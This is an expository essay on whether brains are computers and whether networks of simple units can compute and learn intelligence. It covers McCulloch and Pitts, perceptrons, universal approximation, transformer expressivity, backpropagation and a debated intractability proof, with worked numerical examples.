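1. A computer is something that a user can program, by setting some of its parts in whatever way the user's goal requires.
2. In a brain, those parts would have to be the synapses, the connections between neurons.
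3. No user sets the synapses. They change through biological processes that are part of the brain's own activity.
4. So the brain is not a computer.

Brette argues that evolution did not program the brain, because programming means giving instructions with a goal in mind, whereas natural selection works on random changes and has no goal. The genome doesn't contain a wiring diagram either. It specifies proteins and constrains how the body develops. The genome's small size supports his point. The human genome has about three billion letters, which can carry about six billion bits of information, or one bit for about every 17,000 of the brain's roughly hundred trillion synapses.

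Brette also argues that the brain does not program itself, because learning can change synapses only in certain ways, so a cat, for example, cannot program itself to play chess.

Wang (2026), in *大脑是不是一台计算机？* ("Is the brain a computer?"), uses the same point against Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts's 1943 proof that a network of simple on-off units can carry out any logical function. The network does so only if somebody chooses suitable weights. People who build such models treat the weights as parameters, which stay fixed while the network runs and which the builder can reset, and the activations as variables, which change by themselves. Wang compares this with a lamp, where a person sets the dimmer and the temperature of the bulb then rises by itself.

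Brette argues that synapses are variables too, so the brain has no separate settings and no one to adjust them. He adds that a heap of transistors is not a computer, even though someone could wire it to compute anything computable.

He is right that proving suitable weights exist shows nothing about what a brain does, so the argument also needs premises 4 and 5.

Learning does not require a user who knows the right weights. Engineers choose a network's training examples and a rule for changing its weights. The rule then adjusts the weights, step by step, to values that nobody chose. During training, the weights are variables in Brette's sense. In a brain, development forms the first connections and experience keeps changing them, and people get better at what they practise.

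These changes are not arbitrary, but the argument only requires that they reach some organisation that makes the system intelligent. A cat's brain cannot reach an organisation that lets it play chess, but this is no reason to think that a child's brain cannot.

Part of the dispute is about the word "computer". Wang reports that Blake Richards and Timothy Lillicrap argued in 2022 that the two sides simply use different definitions. The brain is a computer in the computer science sense of a physical device that could in principle compute anything computable, but not in the everyday sense of a manufactured machine that processes inputs step by step. Brette accepts that his conclusion leaves open whether the brain computes without being a computer, and Premise 2 requires only that the brain compute.

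Wang also describes Brette's research on single-celled organisms, which swim away from harm and change their behaviour with experience although they have no neurons. These organisms are good evidence that not all adaptive behaviour comes from neural networks, but weak evidence about human reasoning, which no organism without neurons can match.

Even if Brette's argument succeeded, it would apply only to living things. An artificial network has engineers, users and weights that people can reset, so it is a computer by his definition. His argument does not rule out that such a computer could be intelligent.

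### A useful simplification

Mazviita Chirimuuta, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, accepts that comparing brains to computers has been useful. In *The Brain Abstracted* (2024), she asks how literally scientists should take the comparison. In an interview that Cooperrider (2026) introduces in *Why the brain is not a computer*, she discusses how scientists simplify by drawing analogies, describing things mathematically and explaining wholes by their parts.

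Early in her career she built computational models of cells in the visual system. A standard model of this kind treats the cell much like an artificial unit that takes in the brightness at each point in a small patch of the visual field and outputs a firing rate. It leaves out the cell's chemistry, its growth and nearly everything else that keeps it alive.

She argues that the brain is too complicated to study without leaving things out, and that scientists choose what to keep partly to make it manageable. A model's usefulness therefore does not show that the features it omits are unimportant. She concludes that the success of computational models does not show that the brain is literally a computer with some irrelevant biology attached.

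A defender of premise 2 can answer that every science simplifies, and that a simplified model can still be right about the features it keeps. Astronomers often treat planets as points when they calculate orbits, and although planets aren't points, they do have the masses and orbits in the calculation. Similarly, a brain could really carry out the computation in a model while also doing many other things. The objection then depends on whether the omitted features contribute to intelligence.

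Engineers can partly test this by building a system with only the model's features and seeing whether it solves new problems. Even if it does, the brain may still rely on the omitted features to solve the same problems.

Chirimuuta's argument is therefore a problem for Sutskever's inference from brains to machines, but it does not count against the possibility of intelligent networks. If the comparison is only a helpful analogy, it cannot support his inference, and his prediction has to rest on what machines turn out to be able to do.

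## What networks of simple units can compute

Premise 3 is that some network of simple units can carry out any computation that makes a system intelligent. Since 1943, mathematicians have proved several theorems about what such networks can compute. How much each theorem supports the premise depends on its conditions, especially how many units and how much memory the network may have.

### Neurons as logical statements

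In *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity* (1943), Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts treated a neuron as either firing or not firing at each time step. It fires if, one step earlier, at least a fixed number of its excitatory connections were active and none of its inhibitory connections were. They knew that real neurons are more complicated, but they simplified them so that a neuron's firing could stand for a statement being true and a single neuron could perform a logical operation.

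| Operation | Connection from A | Connection from B | Threshold | Fires if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A AND B | excitatory | excitatory | 2 | both A and B fired |
| A OR B | excitatory | excitatory | 1 | at least one of them fired |
| A AND NOT B | excitatory | inhibitory | 1 | A fired and B did not |

A neuron that computes NOT B must fire when B doesn't, but then it has no input to excite it. The third row solves this if A is a neuron that always fires. A neuron with threshold 1 and an excitatory connection to itself will keep firing once something has started it.

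McCulloch and Pitts used the method to design a net for an illusion. A cold object that touches the skin for a moment can feel warm, while one that stays there feels cold. In their net, the neuron for the sensation of cold computes an AND, firing if the cold receptor fired at two ticks in a row. The neuron for the sensation of heat computes an OR of two conditions. It fires if the heat receptor fired, or if the cold receptor fired at one tick but not the next, and this second condition is an AND NOT. They noted that a different net could have produced the same illusion.

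McCulloch and Pitts proved that, in a net without loops, a logical formula can describe when each neuron fires. Conversely, they proved that for any formula about the inputs over a fixed stretch of past time, there is a net that satisfies it, as long as the formula is false when no input has fired. The proof shows how to build the net, starting with the innermost brackets of the formula and working outwards.

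Engineers now call these building blocks logic gates. According to Piccinini's *The First Computational Theory of Mind and Brain* (2004), John von Neumann used the technique to describe the design of digital computers. *The Genesis of Modern Computing and AI*, by Olshausen and Hillar, traces both digital computers and neural networks to the 1943 paper. A network of simple units can do what a laptop's processor does because the processor is itself such a network.

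### Loops and memory

In a net without loops, an input stops having any effect after a few ticks. Loops can preserve the effect, but McCulloch and Pitts treated them briefly and made some mistakes. The logician Stephen Kleene found this part of their paper obscure and worked out his own account in *Representation of Events in Nerve Nets and Finite Automata* (1951). He proved that nets with loops can do exactly what finite automata, such as Block's drinks machine, can do.

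The easy half of the proof shows that a net of n neurons is a finite automaton. The net has 2^n possible firing patterns, and its current pattern and inputs determine the next one.

For the other half, the drinks machine shows how to turn an automaton into a net, by a construction simpler than Kleene's. Give each combination of state and coin its own neuron, with threshold 2:

- A, for a nickel in S1, which leads to S2
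- B, for a dime in S1, which leads to S1
- C, for a nickel in S2, which leads to S1
- D, for a dime in S2, which leads to S1

One input neuron fires for a nickel and another for a dime. The machine is in S2 if A has just fired, and in S1 if B, C or D has. So C receives excitatory connections from the nickel neuron and from A, while A receives them from the nickel neuron and from B, C and D. B is wired like A, and D like C, but with the dime neuron in place of the nickel neuron. B, C and D also excite an OR neuron that releases the Coke. Suppose B has just fired and a customer puts in two nickels, one per tick. The first nickel makes A fire, and the second makes C fire, so the OR neuron releases a Coke. The same method works for any finite automaton, and the net goes through the same states in the same order as the automaton.

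Kleene also gave an example of a task no finite net can do. The task is to check indefinitely whether an input neuron fires at every perfect square (ticks 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on) and at no other time. The gaps between squares keep growing, and the net receives no input during a gap, so once one of its firing patterns recurs, it repeats the same cycle. A net of ten neurons has only 1,024 patterns, so in a gap longer than that, its pattern no longer determines whether the next firing is due.

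A Turing machine can do this check because it can write the count on its unlimited tape. In their 1943 paper, McCulloch and Pitts stated without proof that a net would match a Turing machine if it had a tape and the means to read and write on it, and that without a tape it could do less. Piccinini points out that the paper contains no proof that its nets could compute whatever a Turing machine can, though many writers, including McCulloch in later years, have claimed that it does.

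This limit does little to weaken premise 3. Brains and computers are finite too, so they could not check the squares forever either. In *Finite Automata and Their Decision Problems*, Rabin and Scott thought that finite automata approximate physical machines better than Turing machines do, and that very few of the functions finite automata cannot compute come up in practice.

### One unit cannot compute exclusive-or

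Later networks replaced McCulloch and Pitts's equal connections with weighted ones. A threshold unit with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, fires if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is at least θ, where w₁ and w₂ are the weights and θ is the threshold. By choosing the weights and the threshold, a designer can make the unit compute AND, OR or AND NOT. No choice makes it compute exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of the two inputs is on. Computing exclusive-or would require the following for the four possible inputs:

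1. Both off, so the unit must stay quiet: 0 < θ.
2. Only the first on, so it must fire: w₁ ≥ θ.
3. Only the second on, so it must fire: w₂ ≥ θ.
4. Both on, so it must stay quiet: w₁ + w₂ < θ.

Adding the second and third gives w₁ + w₂ ≥ 2θ. Since θ is positive, 2θ is larger than θ, so w₁ + w₂ is larger than θ, which contradicts the fourth.

A network with two hidden units can compute XOR. Both hidden units receive the two inputs with weights of 1. One has threshold 1 and computes OR, and the other has threshold 2 and computes AND. The output unit has threshold 1 and receives the OR unit's output with weight 1 and the AND unit's output with weight −1.

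| x₁ | x₂ | OR unit | AND unit | OR minus AND | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The perceptron, which the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt introduced in 1958, also has only one layer of adjustable weights. Its first stage computes many fixed features of a picture, and a single threshold unit then adds them up. In *Perceptrons* (1969), Minsky and Papert asked what such a machine can do if each feature covers only a small part of the picture.

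A perceptron whose features each cover only a limited area cannot tell whether a figure is all in one piece. The proof uses a figure so long that no feature covers both ends. The figure starts out disconnected. Redrawing either end alone connects it, but redrawing both leaves it disconnected. If the perceptron classifies the first three versions correctly, each change alone must raise its sum from below the threshold to above it. Because no feature covers both ends, making both changes raises the sum by the two amounts together, so the perceptron wrongly classifies the last version as connected. The contradiction is the same as for exclusive-or, with the ends of the figure in place of the two inputs.

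Minsky and Papert accepted that a perceptron with unrestricted features could in principle compute anything, but it would need an astronomical number of features. They found that a perceptron could detect whether a figure on a grid of 100 by 100 points is connected only if some of its features each covered many hundreds of points.

They did not prove that networks with several layers of adjustable weights have the same limits. In a passage that Quotewise reproduces, they wrote of "our intuitive judgment that the extension is sterile" and called confirming or rejecting that judgment an important research problem. O'Toole (2026), in *Quote Origin*, calls the judgment "the greatest misjudgment in the history of modern technology". It was partly a doubt that anyone would find a good learning theorem for such networks. The example above with two hidden units shows that extra layers let a network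 compute more.

### Fitting any curve

Because units with a smooth function such as 1/(1 + e^(−x)) have graded outputs, a network of them can trace a curve. Cybenko (1989), in *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, proved how much one hidden layer of them can do. The network takes a list of n numbers between 0 and 1, written x, and computes

G(x) = α₁σ(w₁·x + θ₁) + α₂σ(w₂·x + θ₂) + … + α_Nσ(w_N·x + θ_N).

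Each term is one hidden unit. The product w₁·x is the first unit's weighted sum of the inputs, θ₁ is a number that shifts it, and α₁ is the weight of the unit's connection to the output. The function σ can be any continuous one that approaches 1 for large positive numbers and 0 for large negative ones. Cybenko's theorem is that for every continuous function f of these inputs, and every margin of error ε greater than zero, there is a network of this form with

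|G(x) − f(x)| < ε for every x.

Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White published a similar theorem in the same year.

The one-input case shows why this works. If a unit has a very large weight, its output climbs almost vertically from 0 to 1 at some point on the line. Subtracting the output of a second unit that climbs slightly further to the right leaves a bump, which is 1 between the two points and 0 elsewhere. Ten bumps side by side can approximate the curve y = x² between 0 and 1, if each is a tenth wide and as high as the curve at the middle of its strip. The last bump is 0.95² = 0.9025 high, while the curve there runs from 0.81 to 1, so the error stays below 0.1. The curve is less steep in the other strips, so their errors are smaller. A hundred bumps keep the error below 0.01.

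With two or more inputs, the same subtraction gives a long ridge instead of a bump, and Cybenko argued by contradiction. If there were a continuous function that no such network could come close to, standard theorems would imply a way to spread positive and negative "mass" over the possible inputs, not all of it zero. This mass would be spread so that multiplying any unit's output by the mass at each point and adding up the results gives zero. But units with very large weights split the inputs sharply along any straight boundary, and Cybenko showed that the sum can be zero for all of these splits only if the mass is zero everywhere. So there is no such function.

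The theorem covers only continuous functions, but sorting pictures into cats and dogs requires a sudden change from one answer to another. Cybenko showed that a network can still give the right answer everywhere except in a region whose volume can be made as small as one likes.

### Recurrent networks and unlimited memory

Recurrent networks, which contain loops, can do more if their activations are exact numbers. In the early 1990s Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag proved that such a network can simulate any Turing machine, and that 886 units are enough for a universal one. Each unit in their networks outputs its weighted sum, except that sums below 0 become 0 and sums above 1 become 1.

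A network can store a Turing machine's tape in two activations, one for the squares to the left of the machine's position and one for those to the right. Each activation is a fraction in base 4, in which the digit 1 stands for the symbol 0 and the digit 3 for the symbol 1. If the nearest square holds a 1 and the next a 0, the fraction is 3/4 + 1/16 = 0.8125. To read the nearest symbol, a unit computes 4 × 0.8125 − 2 = 1.25, which it cuts down to 1. If the symbol were 0, the result would be negative and the unit would output 0. To remove the 1, the network computes 4 × 0.8125 − 3 = 0.25, the fraction for a single 0. To add a symbol, it divides the fraction by 4 and adds 1/4 for a 0 or 3/4 for a 1. Units can do each of these steps because each is a weighted sum.

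The network stores its memory in the digits of its activations, using two binary digits per symbol. A standard 32-bit floating-point number has 24 significant binary digits, enough for about twelve symbols. With limited precision, the network is a finite automaton again.

Siegelmann and Sontag also proved that a recurrent network whose weights can be any real numbers could compute things that no Turing machine can, because one weight with infinitely many digits can hold an infinite table of answers. No known physical component could store such a weight.

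### Transformers

Most large language models are transformers, a design that Ashish Vaswani and colleagues at Google introduced in 2017. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each one as a long list of numbers. In each layer, a step called attention updates each token's list with information from earlier tokens. Then a small network with one hidden layer, much like Cybenko's, processes each list separately. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's list into a probability for every possible next token.

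In the attention step, the network uses learned weights to compute three new lists for each token, a query, a key and a value. It compares the current token's query with the key of each earlier token by multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding the products, which gives a score. The scores then become positive shares that add up to 1, and the output is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its share. In symbols,

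output = softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V,

where Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, d is the length of a key, and softmax is the function that turns scores into shares by raising e to the power of each and dividing by the total.

In the sentence "The dog barked at the cat because it was hungry", the scaled scores for the word "it" might be 2 for "dog", 1 for "cat" and 0 for "because", ignoring the other words. Raising e to these scores gives 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and dividing each result by their sum gives shares of about 67%, 24% and 9%. The new list for "it" therefore consists mostly of information about the dog. These shares depend on the text, whereas the connection strengths in an ordinary layer are the same for every input.

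A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it does the same number of sequential steps before each token, however long the text is. This limits what it can compute when it answers immediately. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in 2023 that if the precision of its numbers grows only slowly with the length of the text, it can compute only what threshold units can compute in a fixed number of layers, with the number of units growing no faster than some power of the length.

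Suppose a ball is under one of five cups and the text lists thousands of swaps, such as "swap cups 2 and 5". A finite automaton with only five states can find the ball at the end, and a small recurrent net can follow the swaps one at a time. But complexity theorists generally believe that a fixed number of layers of threshold units cannot do this for lists of every length unless the number of units grows enormously. If they are right, no transformer can always answer such questions immediately.

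A transformer can get around this by writing down the ball's position after each swap. Each token it writes becomes part of its input for the next, so each step needs only the last position and the next swap. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that with a number of written steps proportional to the length of the input, transformers can do whatever finite automata can. If the number of steps may grow as any fixed power of the length, they can solve exactly the problems a Turing machine can solve in time that also grows as a fixed power of the length. Jorge Pérez, Javier Marinković and Pablo Barceló had proved in 2019 that a transformer with exact arithmetic and no limit on its steps can simulate any Turing machine.

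The written text serves as the tape that McCulloch and Pitts wanted to add to their nets. Real models can process only a limited amount of text at once, so they too are finite.

### From the theorems to premise 3

Premise 3 is true of any computation that a Turing machine could do with a limited tape, and of all other Turing machine computations if memory can grow without limit. The results about automata and Turing machines support it best, because the networks in those proofs reproduce the steps of the original machine. Cybenko's theorem concerns only inputs and outputs. A network of bumps is close to a lookup table, with one bump for each entry, and Block used his conversation machine to show why functionalists should not accept a lookup table as intelligent.

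The theorems also give no useful upper limit on how large the network must be. If a picture has 784 pixels and we divide the range of each into ten strips, as in the example of x², there are 10^784 combinations to cover. Cybenko strongly suspected that most approximation problems would require "astronomical numbers of terms".

A counting argument supports him. A function of 300 yes-or-no inputs has 2^300 possible cases, about 2 × 10^90, and can give either answer in each. B bits of weights can distinguish at most 2^B networks, so most of these functions need about 2 × 10^90 bits of weights, more than any physical machine could store. Intelligence is presumably an exception, since the brain produces it with far fewer synapses than that. But this applies to networks only if simple units can do the brain's work in similar numbers.

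Cybenko's proof is by contradiction and does not describe the weights, so it does not help establish premise 4. Minsky and Papert pointed out that a guarantee that learning will eventually succeed is also of little use, because trying every possible setting of the weights would eventually succeed too, so the important question is how long learning takes.

Finally, the theorems give no special reason to think that brains work like these networks, as Brette also objected. Cybenko noted that sums of sine and cosine waves can also approximate any continuous function, but that is no reason to think the brain adds up sine waves. Similarly, McCulloch and Pitts showed that a net whose connections change with learning behaves like some larger net with fixed connections, but they did not regard this equivalence as an explanation of how learning actually happens.

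## How networks learn, from Hebb to large language models

Premise 4 is that learning can produce a network whose computation makes it intelligent. Setting the weights by hand becomes impractical as networks grow, because even two fully connected layers of 100 units each have 10,000 weights between them. Since 1949, researchers have devised a series of rules for learning weights from examples.

### Hebb's rule

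In 1949 the Canadian psychologist Donald Hebb proposed that when one neuron repeatedly helps to make another fire, the connection between them grows stronger. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* gives the version that modellers adopted for artificial networks:

change in weight = learning rate × activation of sender × activation of receiver.

The learning rate is a number that sets the size of each weight change. To teach a network the names of animals, an experimenter switches on the input units for an animal's features and the output unit for its name. The rule then strengthens the connections between those units, so nobody has to choose the weights.

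Hebb's rule can fail because it ignores whether the network's answers are right. Suppose the inputs are "barks", "meows" and "four legs", the outputs are "dog" and "cat", the weights start at 0 and the learning rate is 1. The network trains on one dog and then ten cats. The weight from "four legs" to "cat" is now 10, while the weights from "barks" and "four legs" to "dog" are 1 each. When another dog appears, "cat" receives 10 and "dog" receives 2, so the network classifies the dog as a cat.

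### Learning from mistakes

Rosenblatt (1958), in *The Perceptron*, offered a theory of how a "hypothetical nervous system" might store what it senses and use it to recognise things later. Perceptrons learn by a rule that changes weights only after an error:

change in weight = learning rate × (desired activation − actual activation) × activation of sender.

This rule corrects the mistake about the dog. Suppose "cat" fires when its input is at least 1. The dog makes it fire, so its activation is 1 when it should be 0. The rule then lowers the weight from each active input to "cat" by 1, taking "four legs" from 10 to 9 and "barks" from 0 to −1. After five such corrections the two weights are 5 and −5, which cancel, so the dog no longer makes "cat" fire. A real cat still does, with 10 from "meows" and 5 from "four legs". Barking now counts against "cat", which Hebb's rule could not have achieved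 here because with activations of 0 and 1 it only raises weights.

Rosenblatt proved that if some set of weights gives the right answer to every example, the perceptron rule will eventually reach such a set. No such set exists for a network with a single layer of weights on a problem like exclusive-or. Adding hidden units makes the problem solvable, but the perceptron rule cannot train them because it needs a desired activation for each unit, and examples specify one only for the outputs. If a network classifies a dog as a cat, the example doesn't show which hidden units caused the error.

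Minsky and Papert's doubts about such networks helped deprive connectionists of funding from the US Defense Department, and for more than a decade most AI researchers programmed computers with explicit rules and symbols instead.

### Backpropagation

Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, showed how to calculate how much each hidden unit contributes to a network's error. Others, including Paul Werbos in the 1970s, had found the method earlier, but the 1986 paper made it widely known.

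The smallest useful example is a chain of one input, one hidden unit and one output unit. Each unit passes on its weighted input unchanged. The input is 1, the first weight is 0.5, the second weight is 1, the target output is 1 and the learning rate is 0.5.

1. Run the network forward. The hidden activation is 1 × 0.5 = 0.5, and the output is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5.
2. Find the error at the output: 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.
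3. Change the second weight by learning rate × error × activation of sender, which is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125. It becomes 1.125.
4. Pass the blame back. The hidden unit's share is the output error times the second weight's original value, 0.5 × 1 = 0.5.
5. Change the first weight in the same way, using the hidden unit's share as its error: 0.5 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.25. It becomes 0.75.

The output is now 1 × 0.75 × 1.125, or about 0.84. A second round takes it to about 0.99.

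Step 4 multiplies by the second weight because that weight sets how much the hidden unit affects the output. Raising the hidden activation by 0.01 changes the output by 0.01 times the second weight. If that weight had been −1, the output would have been −0.5 and the error 1.5. The hidden unit's share of the error would then have been −1.5, and the first weight would have gone down. That is the right direction, because a lower hidden activation would have raised the output.

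In a larger network, a hidden unit's share of the error is the sum of the error signals that come back along all its outgoing connections, multiplied by the slope of its activation function. A threshold unit has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so it would pass no error back. Backpropagation therefore needs units with graded outputs. One backward pass gives the direction in which to change every weight to reduce the error, while testing the weights one at a time would take a separate run for each.

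Gradient descent moves all the weights a little in the direction that most reduces the error. Rosenblatt's guarantee does not apply to it, because the weights can settle where every small change makes the error worse even though much better weights exist. Engineers have to try it on a given task to learn whether it finds good weights.

The 1986 paper reported that hidden units came to represent important features of the task, whereas perceptrons had relied on features that people fixed in advance. In the same year Rumelhart, James McClelland and their colleagues published *Parallel Distributed Processing*, two volumes of methods and models covering speech recognition, memory, language comprehension and the past tense of English verbs. Members of the group hoped for accounts of cognition that were both "computationally sufficient and psychologically accurate", in a passage that the philosopher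 Daniel Rothschild (2026) quotes in *The New Associationism*. Computational sufficiency corresponds to premises 3 and 4, and psychological accuracy to premise 5.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* describes two demonstrations from the following years that show what backpropagation made possible. In 1987 Terrence Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg trained NETtalk to turn written English into speech sounds. Its output went from noise to babble to fairly good pronunciation, even of text that was not in the training set. In 1991 Jeffrey Elman reported training a network to predict the next word in sentences built from 23 words. After "Any man that chases dogs that chase cats", the network had to predict "runs" and not "run", despite the two plural nouns in between. It fed its hidden activations back in with each new word, so earlier words could affect its predictions. After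 intensive training, it activated exactly the words that could grammatically come next, even in new sentences.

### Photographs in 2012

Backpropagation transformed image recognition in 2012, when the method was 26 years old. That year Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered their network AlexNet in a contest based on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. They had trained its 60 million weights on 1.2 million pictures in 1,000 categories. Given five guesses per picture, AlexNet missed the right category 15.3% of the time, against 26.2% for the runner-up.

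Fast graphics chips, a large set of labelled pictures and an assumption built into the network's wiring made this feasible. AlexNet is a convolutional network, meaning that it applies the same small detectors at every position in a picture, so it doesn't have to learn to detect an edge separately in each corner. Its first layer has 96 detectors, each covering a patch of 11 by 11 pixels in three colours, so the layer needs 96 × 363 = 34,848 weights. With separate weights at each of the 55 × 55 positions, it would need more than 105 million.

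An assumption like this, which favours some solutions over others before training, is called an inductive bias. Data can partly replace it. In 2020 Google researchers matched the best convolutional networks using transformers, which mostly lack this bias, after first training the transformers on 14 million to 300 million images.

### Text, noise and games

People had to label each of AlexNet's pictures, but text doesn't need labeling by hand because the correct output is the next token. Suppose a model is given "The cat sat on the" and assigns "mat" a probability of 0.1. If the next token is "mat", its desired value is 1, so the error is 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. A wrong token with a probability of 0.3 has a desired value of 0, so its error is −0.3. As in the perceptron rule, each error is the desired value minus the actual value. Backpropagation carries these errors through every layer.

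Next-word prediction is simple to state but hard to do well. To reliably predict what follows "17 × 24 =", for numbers it has never seen together, a network has to multiply. Researchers could therefore train one network on a very large body of text without deciding in advance which abilities it should acquire. Rothschild counts the range of abilities that resulted among the most startling discoveries in the field.

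Image generators learn in a similar way. Engineers add a known amount of random noise to a picture and train a network to predict the noise. The trained network can then start from pure noise and remove it step by step until it has made a new picture.

Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for its actions, looks less like Rosenblatt's rule. In chess, the result comes only at the end of the game, and you can't tell from the result alone which moves were good. Temporal-difference learning solves this by training a network to predict the result from each position, using its own later predictions as targets. If the network estimates the chance of winning at 0.5 and, one move later, at 0.7, the error in the earlier estimate is 0.2. With a learning rate of 0.1, the earlier estimate rises to 0.52. Gerald Tesauro used this method to build a master-level backgammon program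 in the 1990s, and DeepMind later extended it to video games, chess and Go.

Language models now learn from rewards too. A developer gives the model a problem whose answer a program can check, such as writing code that must pass tests, and has it make many attempts. Training then raises the probability of the tokens in attempts that succeeded and lowers it for those that failed. Rewards can teach a model solutions that nobody has written, whereas next-word prediction teaches it to write what people would have written, including their mistakes.

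Eponon, Batyrshin and colleagues (2026), in *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence*, think this method inherited a flaw from behaviourism. Behaviourists ignored what went on inside the learner, and a reward likewise depends only on outputs. A single reward therefore cannot distinguish a system that has learned a rule from one that has memorised the right responses. But the system that memorised will fail on new problems and lose rewards there. A learning rule can also produce inner structure without specifying it, as backpropagation did in the hidden units of the 1986 networks.

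### A modest associationism

Rothschild argues that most of these methods work in the same basic way. They compare an output with a target to get graded feedback, and gradient descent turns that feedback into many small changes. The methods differ mainly in how much work it takes to produce the target, which comes from a person for photographs, from the text for language models, and from the network's own later estimates in chess. He admits that almost any learning problem could be described this way, but he finds it significant that so many could be solved in practice once somebody recast them.

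He thinks this supports associationism, the view that people and animals learn by forming and adjusting associations in response to experience. The classic example is Pavlov's dogs, which learned to expect food when a bell rang. Associationists held that one or two gradual mechanisms account for all learning. Rival theories, which say that people learn by testing hypotheses, are uniform only in a looser sense, because each subject needs its own hypotheses. Gradient descent trains layered networks for vision, language and games with the same rule for changing weights.

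In 1972 Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed that animals also learn from errors, adjusting associations in proportion to how wrong their expectations were. Rescorla later called their rule virtually identical to the error-correcting rule for networks. In an experiment in the late 1960s, Leon Kamin taught rats that a noise came before a shock, then added a light so that both came before the shock. The rats learned almost nothing about the light. Hebb's rule would have strengthened the light's association with the shock, since the two occurred together. An error-correcting rule would leave that association unchanged, because the noise already predicted the shock and there was no error to correct.

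The old argument that neural networks are too weak to produce human abilities has been most clearly undermined. In 2002 the philosopher Peter Carruthers wrote that connectionist models could not, for principled reasons, explain structured thinking or learning from a single example. Rothschild considers that claim no longer plausible. Jerry Fodor's argument that many concepts must be innate, because there was no workable account of how anyone could learn them, is also weakened.

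The support is modest, however, and Rothschild himself notes its limits. Slow training produces systems that work through problems step by step, which looks more like reasoning than conditioning. Attention and convolution go well beyond anything in associationist psychology. A general learning mechanism can also operate on innate structure, so its success is not evidence that babies start as blank slates. Finally, his argument only describes what follows if today's AI systems are useful models of human learning.

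Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, denies that learning from labelled examples happens in nature, since "Squirrels don't go to school". Rothschild replies that animals may construct their own targets, as the chess program does. In mammals, dopamine signals in the brain track the difference between expected and actual reward, much as temporal-difference learning requires. This is good evidence that brains use errors to learn about rewards, but much weaker evidence about how people learn grammar or geometry. It also leaves open whether brains could carry out backpropagation.

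### How much data it takes

A child who hears 15,000 words a day will have heard about 55 million by age ten. Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model, released in 2024, on more than 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words. That is about 200,000 times as many words as the child has heard.

Part of the gap exists because the count leaves out what children learn by seeing, touching, acting and asking questions, while a model trained only on text learns only from words. Children also don't start from random weights. According to *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016), people begin with core concepts such as number, space, agency and objects, and use prior knowledge to learn a lot from little data. Evolution may have supplied these concepts, but it cannot have supplied many facts, because the human genome can hold only about a thousandth of the information that the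 weights of that Llama model take up. Whatever people inherit must be more like AlexNet's repeated detectors than like a trained network.

The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a child who sees a Segway, hears its name, and knows from then on what a Segway is. It described backpropagation as far from explaining this kind of learning from one case. Language models have since narrowed the gap. If a user defines an invented word, a model can use it correctly in the next sentence without any change to its weights. Slow training has produced a network that can learn quickly from its input, but that training needed trillions of words, so it doesn't explain how a child acquires the same ability.

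The gap in data is therefore no objection to premise 4, which requires only that learning can succeed, however much text it takes. But it counts against premise 5, because two learners that need such different amounts of data are unlikely to learn in the same way.

### A proof that learning cannot succeed

Iris van Rooij and colleagues, in *Reclaiming AI as a theoretical tool for cognitive science* (2024), offer a proof that learning human-like cognition from data is intractable. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can sample as many pairs as she likes of a situation and what a person did in it. Her task is to find a program, no longer than some fixed limit, that behaves like a person slightly more often than chance. In symbols, the program A must satisfy

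Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n),

where s is a situation, B_s is the set of things people might do in it, B is the set of all possible behaviours, and n is the number of bits it takes to describe a situation. The margin ε(n) may shrink as n grows, but no faster than one over some fixed power of n. If there are two possible behaviours, only one of them human, and the margin is 1/n², then with 100-bit situations it is enough to be right 50.01% of the time.

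Every other assumption in the proof favours the hypothetical engineer. Cognition is computation, and a suitable program exists. Her data contain no errors, she may use any learning method, including ones not yet invented, and she needs only a reasonable chance of success. If the task is intractable even under these conditions, the argument goes, real engineers with messy data must be worse off.

The proof uses a problem that Shuichi Hirahara showed to be intractable in 2022. The input is a source of examples, each a string of bits labeled 0 or 1. Either a short, fast program predicts every label correctly, or no short program does noticeably better than guessing. The problem is to determine which.

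1. Suppose there were a fast method that always solved Dr. Ingenia's task.
2. Run it on examples from Hirahara's problem, treating the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours.
3. Test the program it produces on fresh examples.
4. If the program beats chance, a perfect program exists. If repeated attempts fail to beat chance, none does.
5. This would solve Hirahara's problem quickly, which is impossible, so there is no such method.

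Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the near future will be a "decoy" that looks human in loose tests but differs from people in an enormous number of situations. They draw the same conclusion about AI meant to reproduce a single human ability, such as language or reasoning.

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, Guerzhoy (2024) finds the flaw in step 2. Hirahara's examples can come from almost any source, so the step works only if the method in step 1 can learn from almost any source. Dr. Ingenia needs a method that learns from just one source, human behaviour, which is highly structured. For example, chess players' moves obey the rules of chess, and people rarely utter random strings of letters. The proof establishes only that no fast method can learn every function that a fast program can compute, which computer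 scientists had long believed.

Guerzhoy tests the argument by replacing "human behaviour" with "the right labels for ImageNet pictures". The mathematics doesn't change, so the same proof would show that AlexNet's task is intractable. A defender could answer that ImageNet pictures have a fixed size, whereas the theorem concerns situations that keep growing. But Guerzhoy's second example, sorting pictures by whether their average brightness is above or below the midpoint, is easy to learn at any size, and the proof would rule it out too.

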